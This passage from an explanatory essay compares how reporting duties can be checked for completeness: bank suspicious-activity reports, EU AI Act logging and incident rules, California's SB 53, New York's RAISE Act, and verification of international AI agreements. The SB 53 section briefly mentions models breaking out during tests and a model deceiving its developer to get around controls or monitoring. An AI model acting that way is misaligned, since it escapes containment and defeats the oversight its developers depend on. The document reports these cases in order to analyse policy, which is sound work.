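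Suspicious activity reports thus made up less than a fifth of the two kinds combined but started almost ten times as many tax investigations as currency reports did. Currency reporting, whose completeness is easy to verify, produced far fewer leads, at least for this agency. A currency report can still be useful years later, when an investigator searches for a name, but a flag about an AI agent's payment is less useful later if its purpose is to let a clerk stop the money in time.

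### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

The October 2025 guidance was part of a wider effort by the Treasury to "de-prioritize low-value activity" (FinCEN, 2025). In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a new rule on banks' anti-money-laundering programmes, with the stated aim of letting institutions concentrate on higher-risk areas (FinCEN, 2026). FinCEN repeats in the proposal that no institution can report everything, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. Once a bank has set up a proper programme, regulators would generally take significant action only over "significant or systemic failures" to carry it out.

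The proposal did not change the reporting thresholds. In July, lawmakers of both parties pressed FinCEN's director to raise them, and she replied that the Treasury might do so (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). By September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was working on higher thresholds for both kinds of report that would account for how long a bank has known its customer (PYMNTS, 2026, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*).

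An earlier FinCEN analysis, cited by GAO, estimated that if both thresholds had been twice as high in 2018, banks would have filed 65% fewer currency reports but only 21% fewer suspicious activity reports. Law enforcement agencies objected that they would lose information they need.

A higher threshold reduces the number of transactions a bank must report, but examiners could still list them all. The same is true of a rule based on how long the bank has had a customer, because the bank's records include the date the account was opened. The April proposal, by contrast, would let a bank comply without reporting every suspicious transaction, which seems sensible when nobody can list the transactions it should have reported.

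### The EU's duties to log events and report incidents

The EU's AI Act requires logs and incident reports for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.

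Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring how the system works, but the provider, the company that develops the system, first has to judge which events those are. For an AI agent, the log could have an entry for every tool call or one per session. *Article 14 at runtime* (2026), a forum post by a developer of logging software, calls how detailed the log must be the largest uncertainty among companies that use such systems.

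The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera images. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. An auditor could look for missing uses by comparing the logged times with the camera's records. But the logs don't have to include inputs that produced no match, so a search that wrongly failed to find someone may leave little record.

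Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to report serious incidents to a national authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report once it establishes that its system probably played a part, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

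People can observe a death, but they have to judge whether an AI system led to it "directly or indirectly". Families, hospitals and the organisation using the system may all notice an unreported death, and the Act requires that organisation to inform the provider and the authorities of any serious incident it identifies. But if a system rejects a job applicant because of her ethnicity, she may never learn that there was anything to report.

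### California and New York

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires companies that train the largest AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform a suitable authority within 24 hours.

Most incidents the law defines involve actual harm. Loss of control over a model, for example, counts only if it causes death or injury. A break-in by a model during a test, like the four that Anthropic disclosed, wouldn't qualify under that heading if nobody was hurt. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer has to recognise the deception, judge its significance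 and report itself, usually based on logs that nobody else can read.

Under SB 53, outsiders can learn of an omission because members of the public can report incidents to the same office and the law protects certain employees who disclose serious dangers. The law also requires the largest developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. They must send these summaries to the office every three months or on another schedule they have given it. Because the summaries are due on set dates, the office can ask why one is missing without knowing anything about the company's models, although a summary that does arrive may still leave something out.

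New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach with a shorter deadline. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced that large developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. The duties are scheduled to start in January 2027. As with a bank's reports of suspicious transactions, the deadline depends on when the company reaches a conclusion, so a slow investigation can delay the report without breaking the 72-hour limit.

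| Duty | Trigger | Who writes the record | Who else could notice an omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 12 | Automatic, for events the provider judged relevant | The AI system | Anyone with an independent record of the same events |
| EU, Article 73 | Mostly observable harm, with a judgement about its cause | The provider | Victims, hospitals, the organisation using the system |
| California, SB 53 | Harm and its cause, or deception that the developer recognises | The developer | The public for injuries, mainly employees for deception |
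| New York, RAISE Act | The developer's finding that an incident occurred | The developer | Much the same people as in California |

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) found that by November 2025 only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted legal duties to report incidents specifically for general-purpose AI. They also compared reporting systems in nine American industries and found that having several channels for different groups of people gives a fuller picture. Reports about pesticides, for instance, come from farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres. If a company leaves out an incident, someone else may still report it.

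Wei and Heim also describe a conflict between learning from incidents and punishing those responsible. People may not volunteer a mistake to a regulator that can fine them. American aviation deals with this through a voluntary system run by NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and can keep the people who report anonymous. Nobody can show that a voluntary system is complete, but it can collect near misses (events that could have caused harm but didn't), which a duty triggered by death or injury leaves out.

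### Checking that nothing is undeclared

Countries that agree to limit or test powerful AI systems would face the same problem with a more determined adversary. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into two tasks. Inspectors must verify that declared uses of computing power are accurate, for example that a model was trained as its developer claims and gets the stated test results. They must also verify that there are no undeclared uses, because a country could pass every inspection of its declared models while training a forbidden one elsewhere.

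The second task has two parts. In known data centres, inspectors would compare the work the chips did with the work the country declared:

*unexplained work = total work − declared work*

Inspectors could estimate a country's total computing from power meters and other sensors, or use devices that intercept data travelling between chips and look for discrepancies. Secure functions built into the chips could also log what the chips do. A country might try to hide forbidden work by exaggerating how much computing its declared work needed. Inspectors therefore have to estimate how efficiently the declared work could run, and detect operations that the country repeated just to fill the time.

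The margin of error matters because the sites are large. If inspectors can measure total work only to within 5%, the operator of a data centre with 20,000 chips could use the equivalent of 1,000 for undeclared work. Across several sites, that could add up to what Baker and colleagues want to detect, which is thousands of chips used for months.

The other part is to establish that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips. Power meters can't detect buildings where nobody has installed them. Baker and colleagues suggest whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work, supplemented by satellite images and public information. Independent sales records from chip factories could also help. If factories had sold a million chips and inspectors had found 985,000, coverage would be 98.5%, but the missing 15,000 would be enough for a large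 secret project.

Whistleblowing works better when more people know the secret. If each of 300 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. But a government that wants to cheat will choose loyal staff and threaten the rest, so the chances would not be independent and would probably be lower than 1%. Baker and colleagues accept that it is unclear how well these methods work, because that depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

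They consider the methods based on people closest to ready, because whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology and could provide some assurance with little preparation. They found plausible answers to every practical difficulty they identified with the technical methods, but many of the devices don't exist yet or haven't been tested against serious attempts to defeat them. They expect that countries could probably get around both the functions built into chips and the external devices until research makes substantial progress.
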